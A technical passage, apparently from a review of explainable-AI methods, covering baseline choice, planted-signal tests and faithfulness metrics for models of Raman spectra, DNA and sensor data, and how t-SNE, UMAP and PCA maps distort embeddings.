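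Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *SpecReX*, the first paper on the method, rejected zero, the obvious replacement value for part of a spectrum, because a stretch of zeros looks like a saturated part of the detector. Suppose a peak with intensities 0.60, 0.90 and 0.60 sits on a background that rises from 0.40 on its left to 0.48 on its right. Replacing the peak with zeros would create a sudden drop on each side. The mean of the whole spectrum, say 0.30, would create smaller drops. A straight line between the background values on either side gives 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46, which removes the peak without creating a sudden drop.

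Real backgrounds curve, so the 2026 version of Spec-ReX joins the ends of the gap with a quadratic curve and adds a little noise. On synthetic spectra, the share of its attribution that landed on the true peaks was 0.22 when the gap was filled with the mean, 0.44 with straight lines and 0.56 with quadratic curves. Zero and the mean were the same in that test because the team had already shifted every spectrum to a mean of zero. Neither kind of join works well if the gap begins and ends halfway up a peak. A straight line would then leave the lower half of the peak in place, with a flat top, and the model might still recognize it.

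In DNA, the vector (0,0,0,0) does not stand for any letter, so a common alternative baseline is a shuffled copy of the sequence, which breaks up motifs but keeps the proportions of A, C, G and T. More careful shuffles also preserve how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs, because C followed by G is unusually rare in human DNA and a plain shuffle would create too many of these pairs. A shuffle can produce a motif by accident, so it's best to average the scores over many shuffles. The scores still leave out anything that shuffling preserves. If a model predicts binding mainly from a high proportion of G and C, its output for the shuffled sequence will be almost as high as for the original, leaving little difference to attribute.

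*A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* (Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues, 2026) compared seven baselines for models that predict a person's ancestry from 229,986 places where people's DNA differs. The team tested each baseline by corrupting the highest-scoring places and measuring how fast accuracy fell. Of the three single-genome baselines, the average of the training data did best, but it was not neutral, because most of the team's 15 models labelled baselines close to it as Puerto Rican. Of the baselines made from sets of genomes, the worst used values drawn at random with equal probability, which resembled no real person's genome. Each single-genome baseline did best when the corrupted values came from that same baseline, so a test with only one kind of corruption can easily favour the wrong baseline.

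For telemetry, engineers can replace a removed reading with an earlier one or an average. Take the bearing whose temperature went 88, 93, 96, 91 °C. Replacing the 96 with the previous reading gives 88, 93, 93, 91, which looks natural. But 93 is still above the critical 90 °C, so the output of a model that detects overheating would barely change, and the 96 would seem unimportant. Replacing the 96 with a long-run average of, say, 70 removes the high reading, but the bearing then appears to cool by 23 degrees in one second and heat up again in the next, and this sudden dip might change the model's output instead.

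The baseline also affects which kinds of evidence can get credit. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a damage-detection model that uses pressure sensors on an airfoil. It compares three baselines: zeros, which represent an airfoil with no aerodynamic load, each sensor's mean, and the original signal with each sensor's mean subtracted. Suppose a sensor averages 3.1 and briefly reads 3.4 (made-up numbers). Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 3.4 with zeros and 0.3 with the mean. With the mean-subtracted signal, the baseline is 0.3 and the difference is 3.1. The mean baseline therefore gives credit only for fluctuations, while the mean-subtracted baseline gives credit only for steady levels. An engineer who used just one of these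 two could conclude that the model ignores the other kind of evidence.

Unnatural fills are a problem because training doesn't constrain a model's output on inputs unlike the training data. If the output falls after software zeroes part of a spectrum, the cause may be the missing peak or the abrupt edges that zeroing created. Smoother fills reduce this risk but don't remove it. Spec-ReX grew out of an image program called ReX. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake use ReX in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) and accept that virtually every masked image it creates falls outside the distribution of the model's training data.

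Filling the masked part of an input as realistically as possible can hide the model's reliance on that part. Suppose peaks A and B in a spectrum come from the same molecule, so that real samples have both or neither. A spectrum with only one of them is unnatural, however smooth the fill. A program that predicted the missing part from the rest of the spectrum would therefore use peak B to restore peak A. Masking A would then have no effect, even if the model relied on A alone. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the fill method, and that studies should report these choices.

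### Why gradients on DNA carry noise

Plain gradients need no baseline, but on DNA they include a component that the training data can't constrain. The four numbers that encode a letter always add up to 1, so the data contain no examples of how the output should change if all four rise together.

This makes the gradient arbitrary. If the four numbers are *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, adding the term 5(*x* + *y* + *z* + *w* − 1) to a trained model's output changes none of its predictions, because the term is zero for any real sequence. But all four gradients at that position rise by 5. A saliency map would show a tall letter there, although the model treats real DNA exactly as before.

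Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the unconstrained part by subtracting the mean of the four components at each position. Suppose the gradient is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The mean is 2.4/4 = 0.6, so the corrected gradient is:

(0.9 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.6) = (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1)

The differences between letters stay the same. A's score is 0.4 higher than C's both before and after, and this difference estimates the effect of swapping one for the other. But a saliency map usually shows only the score of the letter in the sequence. If that letter is C, its score goes from 0.5 to −0.1, so a letter that seemed to support the prediction now counts slightly against it.

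Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the directions that real data can constrain. In the example it is about 74 degrees, so the gradient is mostly noise. In their trained networks, 5 to 15 per cent of positions in each map had an angle above 60 degrees, and 20 to 40 per cent were above 30. The correction also improved integrated gradients and takes one line of code. They recommend always applying it, though many of the affected positions have low scores anyway. It does not remove noise from other sources. Methods that only swap one real letter for another don't need the correction, because every sequence they test is valid.

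### Points, zones and segments

Neighbouring points in a spectrum usually rise and fall together because they belong to the same peak. A broad peak therefore raises the same problem as the two-peak example, but with many points instead of two peaks. If any one of those points would be enough for the model, masking a single point doesn't change the output. Shapley values divide the credit among all the points, so a broad peak can look weaker than a narrow one that contributed less in total.

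Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues (2024) ran into these problems in *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME* with a network that identifies cooking oils from 584-point Raman spectra. For one sesame oil sample, SHAP gave a large positive score at wavenumber 1,661 and large negative scores at 1,658 and 1,664. The spectrometer's resolution was 4 wavenumbers, so a real sample could hardly raise the middle point while lowering the two beside it.

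They score whole zones of the spectrum instead of separate points. The software places zone boundaries at the valleys between peaks, or an expert draws them. The software then replaces an entire zone with the same zone from another real spectrum, or sharpens or smooths the original, and calculates SHAP or LIME scores for the zones. The sesame spectrum had 22 zones, which gives about 4.2 million combinations of changed and unchanged zones, compared with more than 10¹⁷⁵ for its 584 separate points.

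The zones also made the explanation shorter. The network's output for the sesame sample was 0.809 above its average output. With single points, the 575 points outside the top nine accounted for 57 or 66 per cent of that difference, depending on the version of SHAP. With zones, those outside the top nine accounted for 11 per cent. This comparison favours the zones, since nine zones are 41 per cent of all the zones and nine points are under 2 per cent of all the points. Still, a chemist can look up nine zones in a table of known peaks. The scores from LIME varied from run to run, even somewhat with zones, and Contreras and colleagues advise against using LIME for Raman spectra.

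Time segments serve the same purpose for telemetry. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza et al., 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a signal into segments and found that the number of segments mattered more than where the boundaries were. Equal-length segments usually worked best. The paper also recommends dividing each segment's score by the segment's length before plotting it point by point. If a segment of 30 readings scores 0.6, each reading then gets 0.02 and the total stays at 0.6. Giving each reading the full 0.6 would raise the total to 18.

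Scoring time segments alone is not enough to explain a model that relies on several sensors' readings changing together. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) describes a program that groups sensors whose readings depend on one another, looks for times when the group's behaviour changes, and gives each group one score for each stretch of time. *ShapeX* (2025) instead cuts the signal around characteristic shapes that a separate network has learned.

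A zone's score hides differences within the zone. If one half raises the output by 0.4 and the other half lowers it by 0.4, the zone may score zero. This can happen when a model uses a peak's exact position, because a small shift raises the intensity on one side of the peak and lowers it on the other. Blake and colleagues suspected this of a model that separated samples with and without DNA, because SHAP's highest scores were at positions 1,002 for one class and 1,001 for the other. A zone score would have shown at most that the model used that peak.

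Boundaries that an expert draws in advance can also make a bad reason look like a good one. If a model relies on a narrow instrument fault inside a zone labelled "lipids", the explanation will give "lipids" as the reason. An overseer can check for this by cutting the highest-scoring zone in half and scoring each half separately, much as Spec-ReX does automatically. But smaller pieces bring back the problem of filling gaps naturally, which is harder in the middle of a peak than between two valleys.

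## Faithful or merely plausible: tests with planted signals

Suppose a network sorts tissue spectra into healthy and cancerous by detecting a slight fault in the spectrometer that a hospital used for most of its cancer patients. A heat map that highlights the fault is faithful, but a chemist may reject it as implausible. The chemist may instead accept an unfaithful heat map that highlights a well-known DNA peak, because it looks plausible.

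Accepting the wrong map is the harder mistake to catch, because people have less reason to investigate a map that looks sensible than one that looks odd. A viewer can notice the lawn around a dog, but a chemist can't spot an instrument fault among a thousand intensities. The natural check is to look up the highlighted region in a table of known peaks, but several substances can contribute to one region, so many regions will match something. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) makes the similar point that even an expert can't easily judge whether a map of sensor readings shows the model's reasoning.

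Researchers therefore add patterns, called planted signals, to test data so they know in advance where a correct explanation should point.

### Peaks in known places

Blake and colleagues compared Spec-ReX, SHAP and Grad-CAM in four stages, starting with simulated spectra and ending with human tissue. For the first stage, they mixed library spectra of pure substances, such as collagen and lactate, added noise, and shifted the results by up to five wavenumbers. They left 4,000 of these mixtures unchanged as class 0 and added artificial peaks to the others: one at wavenumber 783 for class 1, two at 497 and 1,485 for class 2, and three at 1,099, 1,337 and 1,375 for class 3. A small convolutional network learned to distinguish the four classes with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The classes differed only in their planted peaks, so the network must have used at least some of them.

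One way to score a map is by its concentration, the share of all the attribution that lands on the planted peaks:

concentration = (sum of scores on planted peaks) / (sum of all scores)

Spec-ReX with quadratic filling reached 0.56, the best version of SHAP reached 0.26, and Grad-CAM reached 0.01. SHAP found the peaks but also gave scores to many regions that contained nothing useful.

Another measure is overlap, or intersection over union. The software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, keeps the points that score above 0.5, and calculates:

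overlap = (points both highlighted and planted) / (points either highlighted or planted)

On overlap, Spec-ReX scored only 0.10 and SHAP 0.09, but very different maps can have the same overlap. If a planted peak is 20 points wide, a map that highlights only the two points at its tip has an overlap of 2/20 = 0.10. A map that highlights 200 points, including all 20 in the peak, has an overlap of 20/200 = 0.10. If all highlighted points score equally and the rest score zero, the concentration is 1.0 for the narrow map and 0.1 for the broad one.

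Concentration also has weaknesses. A map that puts all its attribution on one of class 3's peaks gets a perfect 1.0, even if the network used all three. A near miss also counts the same as a complete miss. Grad-CAM scored 0.01 even though its broad humps were centred close to the right peaks.

Both measures compare the map with the data, but a faithful map should show what the network uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction. In Blake and colleagues' test, a network could recognize class 3 from the peak at 1,099 alone, since no other class has it. A faithful map would then omit two planted peaks and score lower as a result. The same problem arises with DNA. In *BaGGLS*, Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026) search attribution scores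 for pairs of motifs that act together, and acknowledge that their method can't recover a pair the network never learned.

Researchers can narrow this gap between data and network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*, so that a network can't identify a shape from its usual surroundings. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with hand-built networks, whose design determines the correct attribution. However, these networks may be much easier to explain than ones trained on data.

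### Scoring a map without knowing the answer

Real spectra don't come with labels showing which points hold the evidence, so researchers usually change the input and record how the model's output changes. An insertion curve starts with a baseline spectrum and restores the original points in order of their scores on the map, highest first, recording the model's confidence in the original prediction after each step. If the highest-scoring points contain enough evidence for the prediction, confidence rises early and the area under the curve is close to 1. A deletion curve starts with the full spectrum and removes the highest-scoring points first, so a smaller area is better.

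Blake and colleagues also calculated these curves for the planted peaks, where they could compare them with the known answer:

| Method | Concentration | Overlap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-ReX, gaps filled with a quadratic curve | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Spec-ReX, gaps filled with the minimum | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| SHAP, average spectrum as baseline | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
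| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

A version of Spec-ReX got the highest insertion score even though it put less than a tenth of its attribution on the planted peaks. Grad-CAM also beat SHAP on insertion, perhaps because restoring a broad hump soon brings back the peak beside it. So a good insertion score shows only that the network's confidence recovers quickly as the software restores points in the order the map ranks them, not that the map highlights the right places. Most of the partly restored spectra are also unlike anything in the network's training data.

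Remove-and-retrain deals with those unnatural inputs by removing the highest-scoring parts from the data, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The new model was trained on data with gaps, but it may not work like the original. If peaks A and B come from the same molecule, the new model can use B instead of A and be just as accurate, even though the original relied on A alone.

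The new model can also learn the diagnosis from where the gaps are, if the software tends to remove different regions from cancerous and healthy spectra. *TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, which it calls signalling. A program that learns to produce explanations may encode the label in them, for example by using large values for one class and small values for the other, without showing which parts of the input the model used.

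F-Fidelity is a compromise between these approaches. It briefly retrains the original model on inputs with gaps that do not depend on any explanation, then measures how much performance drops when the highest-scoring parts are removed and when the lowest-scoring parts are removed. On the planted peaks, removing the parts that the quadratic version of Spec-ReX scored lowest caused a drop of 0.00, which is ideal. But removing its highest-scoring parts caused a drop of only 0.02, compared with 0.17 for SHAP. The drop for the lowest-scoring parts can be zero just because the model tolerates gaps well, so that result means little without a large drop for the highest-scoring parts.

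Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that these disagreements have a more basic cause than measurement error. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a heat map doesn't specify which claim it makes. It might mean that the output depends on the highlighted parts, that those parts are enough to produce the output, or that the scores predict how much the output would change. The three researchers sort eight existing measures into three groups, one for each claim.

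Two of the eight are easy to apply to the two-peak classifiers from the previous section:

comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without the highlighted parts

sufficiency = output for the full input − output for the highlighted parts alone

A map scores better when its comprehensiveness is higher and its sufficiency is lower. Suppose the spectrum contains both peaks and the map highlights only peak A. If either peak is enough for the classifier, both measures equal 1 − 1 = 0, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. If the classifier needs both peaks, both measures equal 1 − 0 = 1, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

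Both measures are valid, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose between them according to how they will use the explanation. A technician who suspects that peak A is contamination should use comprehensiveness. An insertion curve wouldn't help, because it tests whether the highlighted parts are enough to produce the model's output.

### From simulated DNA to human tissue

In the second stage, Blake and colleagues simulated four biochemical mixtures, two of which contained DNA, and trained a network to detect the DNA. DNA has many peaks, and the network could use any of them. All three methods highlighted regions associated with DNA but ranked them differently. Spec-ReX favoured wavenumbers around 1,336, 1,374 and 1,419, while SHAP's strongest scores were at 1,153 and 816. SHAP's maps hit 31 per cent of the known DNA peaks, Spec-ReX's 24 per cent and Grad-CAM's 11 per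 cent.

Blake and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which SHAP picks up more of the evidence and Spec-ReX includes less irrelevant material. That is reasonable if the network used most of the DNA peaks, but they also suspect that it used only a few. In that case, a map that marks more peaks isn't necessarily better.

For the third stage, Blake and colleagues made the four mixtures in the laboratory, dried them on steel slides and measured 16,107 real spectra. They also added a "dustbin" class of artificial junk spectra. The network reached 93.3 per cent accuracy on samples kept out of training. For the samples with DNA, SHAP's highest score was at 1,002, Grad-CAM's were above 1,650, and Spec-ReX picked out 1,342–1,437 and 1,070–1,084. Blake and colleagues considered all these regions biochemically plausible. A chemist who had seen any one of the maps alone might well have accepted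 it.

Grad-CAM hit 34 per cent of the reference DNA peaks, compared with 2 per cent for Spec-ReX and none for SHAP. The ranking was reversed on the deletion curves, where lower is better, with SHAP scoring 0.05, Spec-ReX 0.19 and Grad-CAM 0.36. This would make sense if the network relied on the small shift between 1,001 and 1,002 that Blake and colleagues suspected, rather than on the reference peaks. Grad-CAM's map may therefore have been the least faithful of the three, even though it matched those peaks best.

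The last stage used tissue from patients, for which nobody knows the correct attribution. One task was to distinguish normal oesophageal tissue from cancer and advanced precancerous changes using a data set of Raman spectra. Blake and colleagues trained two networks on spectra from two instruments and tested them on spectra from a third. The smaller network was 89.7 per cent accurate, and the larger one, which was first trained on spectra of bacteria, was 81.5 per cent accurate. The explanations highlighted different regions of the spectra for the two networks.

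Unfaithful maps could produce such a difference, but Blake and colleagues think the networks had learned different strategies. That is easy to believe when a spectrum contains several pieces of evidence for the same diagnosis. If they are right, a heat map describes one model and can't by itself identify a disease marker. A laboratory that replaces its model would also have to examine the new one from scratch, even if the task and data stay the same.

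The other data set contained infrared spectra of benign and malignant tissue from the mouth. It was small, so Blake and colleagues used a simple linear model, which was 93.5 per cent accurate, and evaluated the explanations by removing regions of the spectra and retraining the model. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points when they used Spec-ReX to choose the regions, 1.5 points when they used SHAP and 1.6 points when they chose at random, all within the margin of error. The lack of a difference from random removal doesn't show that the explanations were wrong. Infrared spectra contain so much redundant information that the retrained model could make up for the loss of almost any region, so the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

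### Sensor data since 2020

The same problems appeared earlier in research on time series, which include telemetry. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) made 70 data sets, most of them grids of 50 simulated sensors and 50 time steps. They filled each grid with a random background, then added a constant to a block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained four kinds of network and explained them with ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients and estimated Shapley values.

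The reported networks were more than 95 per cent accurate, but most combinations of network and method failed to find the planted cells reliably, and many did about as well as random scores. The maps often highlighted the right moment, but across nearly every sensor. In a plant with 200 sensors, an engineer could learn from such a map when something happened but not which sensors were involved.

Ismail and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring cells and measured how much accuracy fell. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest falls were the worst at finding the planted cells. Unnatural fill values can't explain this, because the team refilled the masked cells from the same random process that had generated the background. The team improved the maps modestly by scoring the time steps first and then the sensors within the important steps. On one data set, this raised a combined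 measure of precision (the share of highlighted cells that were planted) and recall (the share of planted cells that were highlighted) from 0.33 to 0.40.

Löffler and colleagues then tested nine methods using six other measures of quality. One measure is whether a map changes when the network's weights are scrambled, since a map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. The six measures were almost uncorrelated, and no method did best on all of them.

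In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same stretch of real data at three positions within a larger frame of noise. They compared how the saliency maps ranked the points in that stretch, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On electricity demand data, average agreement was between 0.85 and 0.94 for an LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time, and between −0.05 and 0.04 for a transformer, which compares all the steps with one another.

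An overseer watching a live sensor feed would see the transformer's explanation change just because the same event had moved along the screen. But consistency isn't enough, because a program that always gave later readings higher scores would be perfectly consistent without describing the model at all.

Newer methods often do better than the ones Ismail and colleagues tested, but the results depend on the measure. Suppose removing one reading lowers a model's output by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. If a test removes both at once, the output doesn't change, and a map that correctly found both readings scores zero. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) removes the readings one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.6 in this example.

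Plain integrated gradients scored 0.342 by this measure for a model that predicted deaths from hospital records. TIMEX++, which had beaten earlier methods in its own tests in 2024, scored 0.027. Jang and colleagues' new version of integrated gradients did slightly better than the plain one, at 0.366. They acknowledge that a map's score can be inflated if it alternates between readings with opposite effects.

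Results also vary with the data. *NVExplain* (2026) evaluates explanations of forecasts by replacing the highest-scoring past readings with an average and measuring how far the forecast moves. It tests attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to weight past readings, because people sometimes treat them as a ready-made explanation. On weather data, attention weights passed 54.2 per cent of the time and random scores 7.4 per cent. On exchange rates, attention weights did worse than random scores, passing 13.3 per cent of the time against 17.3 per cent. The pass rate of TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, ranged from 44.4 per cent on one data set to 99.1 per cent on another.

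Even with simple planted signals, two reasonable tests can disagree about which class has the better attribution maps. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) planted a step, pulse, wave or ramp in random noise, with two classes that differed only in the height or length of the pattern. The maps for the taller or longer class scored better on overlap with the planted pattern in seven of the eight data sets. The other class's maps scored better in six of the eight when the test was the effect of replacing high-scoring readings. The correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

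Part of the reason may be that a model doesn't need the whole pattern. If a temperature jumps and stays high for 60 readings, a model can recognize the step from the jump alone. A map that highlights only the jump would be faithful but would miss most of the planted pattern. Baer and colleagues found that the methods tended to focus on such changes when the pattern was a step.

Menadjiev and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods can reverse depending on what replaces a removed part of the signal. Their method, GRAIL, uses a realistic generated replacement. They measured faithfulness by the correlation between the score a method gave a region and the model's response when they removed that region. On signals with planted patterns, GRAIL scored 0.87 and integrated gradients −0.29 when the test used GRAIL's kind of replacement. With a cruder replacement, GRAIL scored −0.18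 and integrated gradients 0.57. They call this teaching to the test and report both results for every method.

On real heartbeats the conflict was much smaller: GRAIL led 0.83 to 0.52 with realistic replacements and trailed 0.37 to 0.43 with crude ones. But it remained large on one set of industrial sensor data, where GRAIL led 0.86 to 0.08 and trailed 0.05 to 0.31. A plant engineer therefore can't assume that the conflict will be as small as it was for heartbeats.

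Tests on real data sometimes use experts' labels as the correct answer. *ShapeX*, for example, takes the QRS complexes in an ECG as the regions that a map should highlight, because cardiologists consider them critical for diagnosing an abnormal rhythm. Such a test mainly measures plausibility, because a model might detect the same abnormality from another part of the trace, and a map that faithfully showed this would score poorly.

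### Can people trust a method that passes?

Researchers plant signals mainly to learn which methods to trust on real data. They reason that a method that reliably finds planted signals should also find the real evidence a model uses. This reasoning holds only if real signals resemble planted ones in the ways that affect how easy they are to find.

Results on planted signals often don't carry over to real data. A planted signal is usually a compact pattern added to an unrelated background, and it is the only evidence available. Real peaks overlap, shift with sample preparation, and repeat one another's information. In Blake and colleagues' experiments, success at one stage was a poor guide to the next. On the insertion measure, SHAP ranked last with planted peaks, first with simulated DNA, last with real DNA and first with oesophageal tissue. Someone who chose a method from the planted-peak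 results alone would have rejected the one that did best on the tissue by that measure.

The designer of a benchmark can also favour a method without meaning to. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants signals that directly follow the assumptions behind its own method. The test doesn't need to mask anything, so it avoids the problem of choosing a fill. But success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, and they may not hold in a power station. Shared tools should make such choices easier to compare. Each study had been writing its own tool from scratch, so Baer (2026) offers *xaitimesynth*, which generates planted time series and scores the maps. Its signals still consist of a background plus a pattern in one place.

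Failure on an easy planted signal is still informative. If a method can't find a block of raised readings in plain noise, people have little reason to trust it with a subtle pattern across forty correlated sensors. The failures that Ismail and colleagues found are therefore more informative than any later success on similar data.

However, artificial data can be harder for a method than real data. Menadjiev and colleagues also trained a fast version of GRAIL to imitate the slow calculation. It was roughly as faithful as existing methods on real heartbeats but did worse on synthetic signals, which had too little structure for it to learn from. A failed test therefore counts most against a method when the test data resemble the data the method will have to explain.

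A laboratory could make the test more realistic by adding a known peak to its own spectra, which would keep the real background and the quirks of its instrument. It could then train a copy of its model to detect the peak and check whether the explanation method finds it. This wouldn't reveal what evidence the original model uses, however. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever it switches to a different kind of network, because Ismail and colleagues found that the kind of network affected the quality of the maps more than the choice of attribution method did.

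## Projection: two-dimensional maps of embeddings and how they mislead

Attribution can show which parts of an input a model used, but the individual numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a person. A cardiologist can't do much with the fact that the 17th of an embedding's 80 numbers contributed most to a prediction. Knowing which other patients' heartbeats have similar embeddings may help more. If the ten most similar heartbeats all came from people with the same disease, the cardiologist has learned something without having to interpret the numbers.

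A projection shows these similarities as a map. Each item becomes a dot, and items with similar embeddings are supposed to land close together. But a flat map can't preserve every distance. Three items that are equally far apart form a triangle with equal sides, and a fourth item at the same distance from all three would have to sit off the page. Embeddings with hundreds of numbers can include hundreds of items that are all equally far apart, so every projection method has to distort some distances.

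### Keeping variance or keeping neighbours

Principal component analysis (PCA) is designed to preserve variance, a measure of how widely the items spread. The software first subtracts each number's average over all the items, which centres the cloud of points at zero. It then finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, called the first principal component, and the widest direction at right angles to it. An item's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the map.

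Each coordinate in a PCA map is a weighted sum of the original numbers, and people can inspect the weights. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that applied PCA to infrared spectra of pollen from five species of grass. The map separated two groups of species, and the weights were most extreme near wavenumbers 1,678 and 945, which match known vibrations of proteins and carbohydrates. A chemist could therefore interpret the axes chemically. When PCA is applied to an embedding, the weights show only which of the embedding's numbers contribute most to each axis, not what those numbers represent.

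PCA can hide a gap between two groups but can't invent one, because flattening points onto a plane never moves two of them further apart. Dots that overlap may still be far apart along a third component, as two aircraft at different heights can overlap on a radar screen. This happens more often when the first two components hold little of the variance. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes examples where the first two components held 49.1 per cent of the variance for preprocessed data on mouse brain cells, 6.6 per cent for embeddings of Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8 per cent for human genotypes.

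The other two popular methods give up on large distances and try to keep each item's nearest neighbours. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. For each item *i*, it divides a total share of 1 among all the other items, with more going to the closer ones:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j* in the original data, the sum runs over every item *k* except *i*, and σᵢ sets how quickly the shares fall with distance. Suppose item *i* is compared with only two others, at squared distances of 1 and 9, and 2σᵢ² is 4. The numerators are exp(−0.25) = 0.78 and exp(−2.25) = 0.11, so the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12.

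The user sets σ indirectly, through the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each item should have. The software adjusts σ for each item until the entropy of its shares (the measure of disagreement used in sequence logos) equals log₂ of the perplexity. If 30 neighbours had equal shares, the perplexity would be 30. In the two-item example it is about 1.4. Items in crowded regions get a smaller σ than items in sparse ones, which is why the maps are a poor guide to how dense a cluster is.

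Next, t-SNE averages the shares in both directions, so that each pair of items has a single affinity:

*p*ᵢⱼ = [*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)] / 2*n*

where *n* is the number of items. It calculates affinities for the dots on the map with a different formula:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *m*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *m*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

where *m*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots and the sum runs over all pairs. This function falls more slowly with distance than the exponential, so the dots have room to spread out instead of crowding together in the middle. Finally, the software moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

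mismatch = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

A pair with a high *p* and a low *q* adds a lot to this total, so the method penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing non-neighbours close together. The steps stop when no small move lowers the total, and a different starting arrangement can lead to a different map.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which dates from 2018, begins by linking each item to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It weights the links by closeness and merges them into one network. It then arranges the dots to minimize a cross-entropy, which for a pair with weight *w* in the data and *v* on the map is:

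−*w* log *v* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *v*)

The first term in UMAP's loss pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE also balances attraction against repulsion, but UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter.

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets. The t-SNE maps kept the largest share of each item's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to keep all distances, best preserved the overall pattern of distances. In the mouse brain cell data, for example, PCA showed three major classes. The t-SNE and UMAP maps showed about a dozen separate families of cells but not which families belonged to the same class.

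### One map, many possible data sets

Two tight islands on a t-SNE map look like two very different kinds of item. To measure how different they really are, statisticians often use the silhouette score. For each item, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Then:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score for the whole data set is the average over all items. A score near 1 means the clusters are small and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated.

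*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that no one can infer a data set's silhouette score from its t-SNE map. For any clustered data set, it is possible to construct another whose silhouette score is as close to zero as desired, but which has exactly the same set of possible maps at every perplexity.

In the proof, adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for the shares by exp(−*C* / 2σ²). This factor cancels, so the shares stay the same. In the two-item example, adding 100 changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, but the closer item still gets exp(8/4) = 7.4 times the share of the other, so the shares are still 0.88 and 0.12.

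Suppose every squared distance is 1 within each of two clusters and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, so the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become √101 = 10.05 and √109 = 10.44, and the score falls to (10.44 − 10.05)/10.44, or about 0.04, but the map does not change. If the clusters were healthy and failing machines, an engineer might conclude from the map that the two have little in common, even though a failing machine was only 4 per cent further from a healthy one than healthy machines were from each other.

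The clusters with a score of 0.04 are still real, in the sense that every item's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster. Such data could arise if each item had an extra number of its own, equal to √50 for that item and zero for all the others. Any two items would then differ by √50 in two of the new numbers, which would add 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Random noise spread over thousands of dimensions has nearly the same effect. So the property that lets t-SNE exaggerate clusters may also let it find clusters that noise has almost hidden, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. The map can be a good guide to whether there are groups but a poor guide to how different they are.

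The team also took a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and built a weakly separated counterpart. The t-SNE maps of the two data sets were nearly indistinguishable. The constant does not cancel exactly in UMAP, and the clusters changed position, but the two UMAP maps also looked much alike. Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which also prevents exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different silhouette scores.

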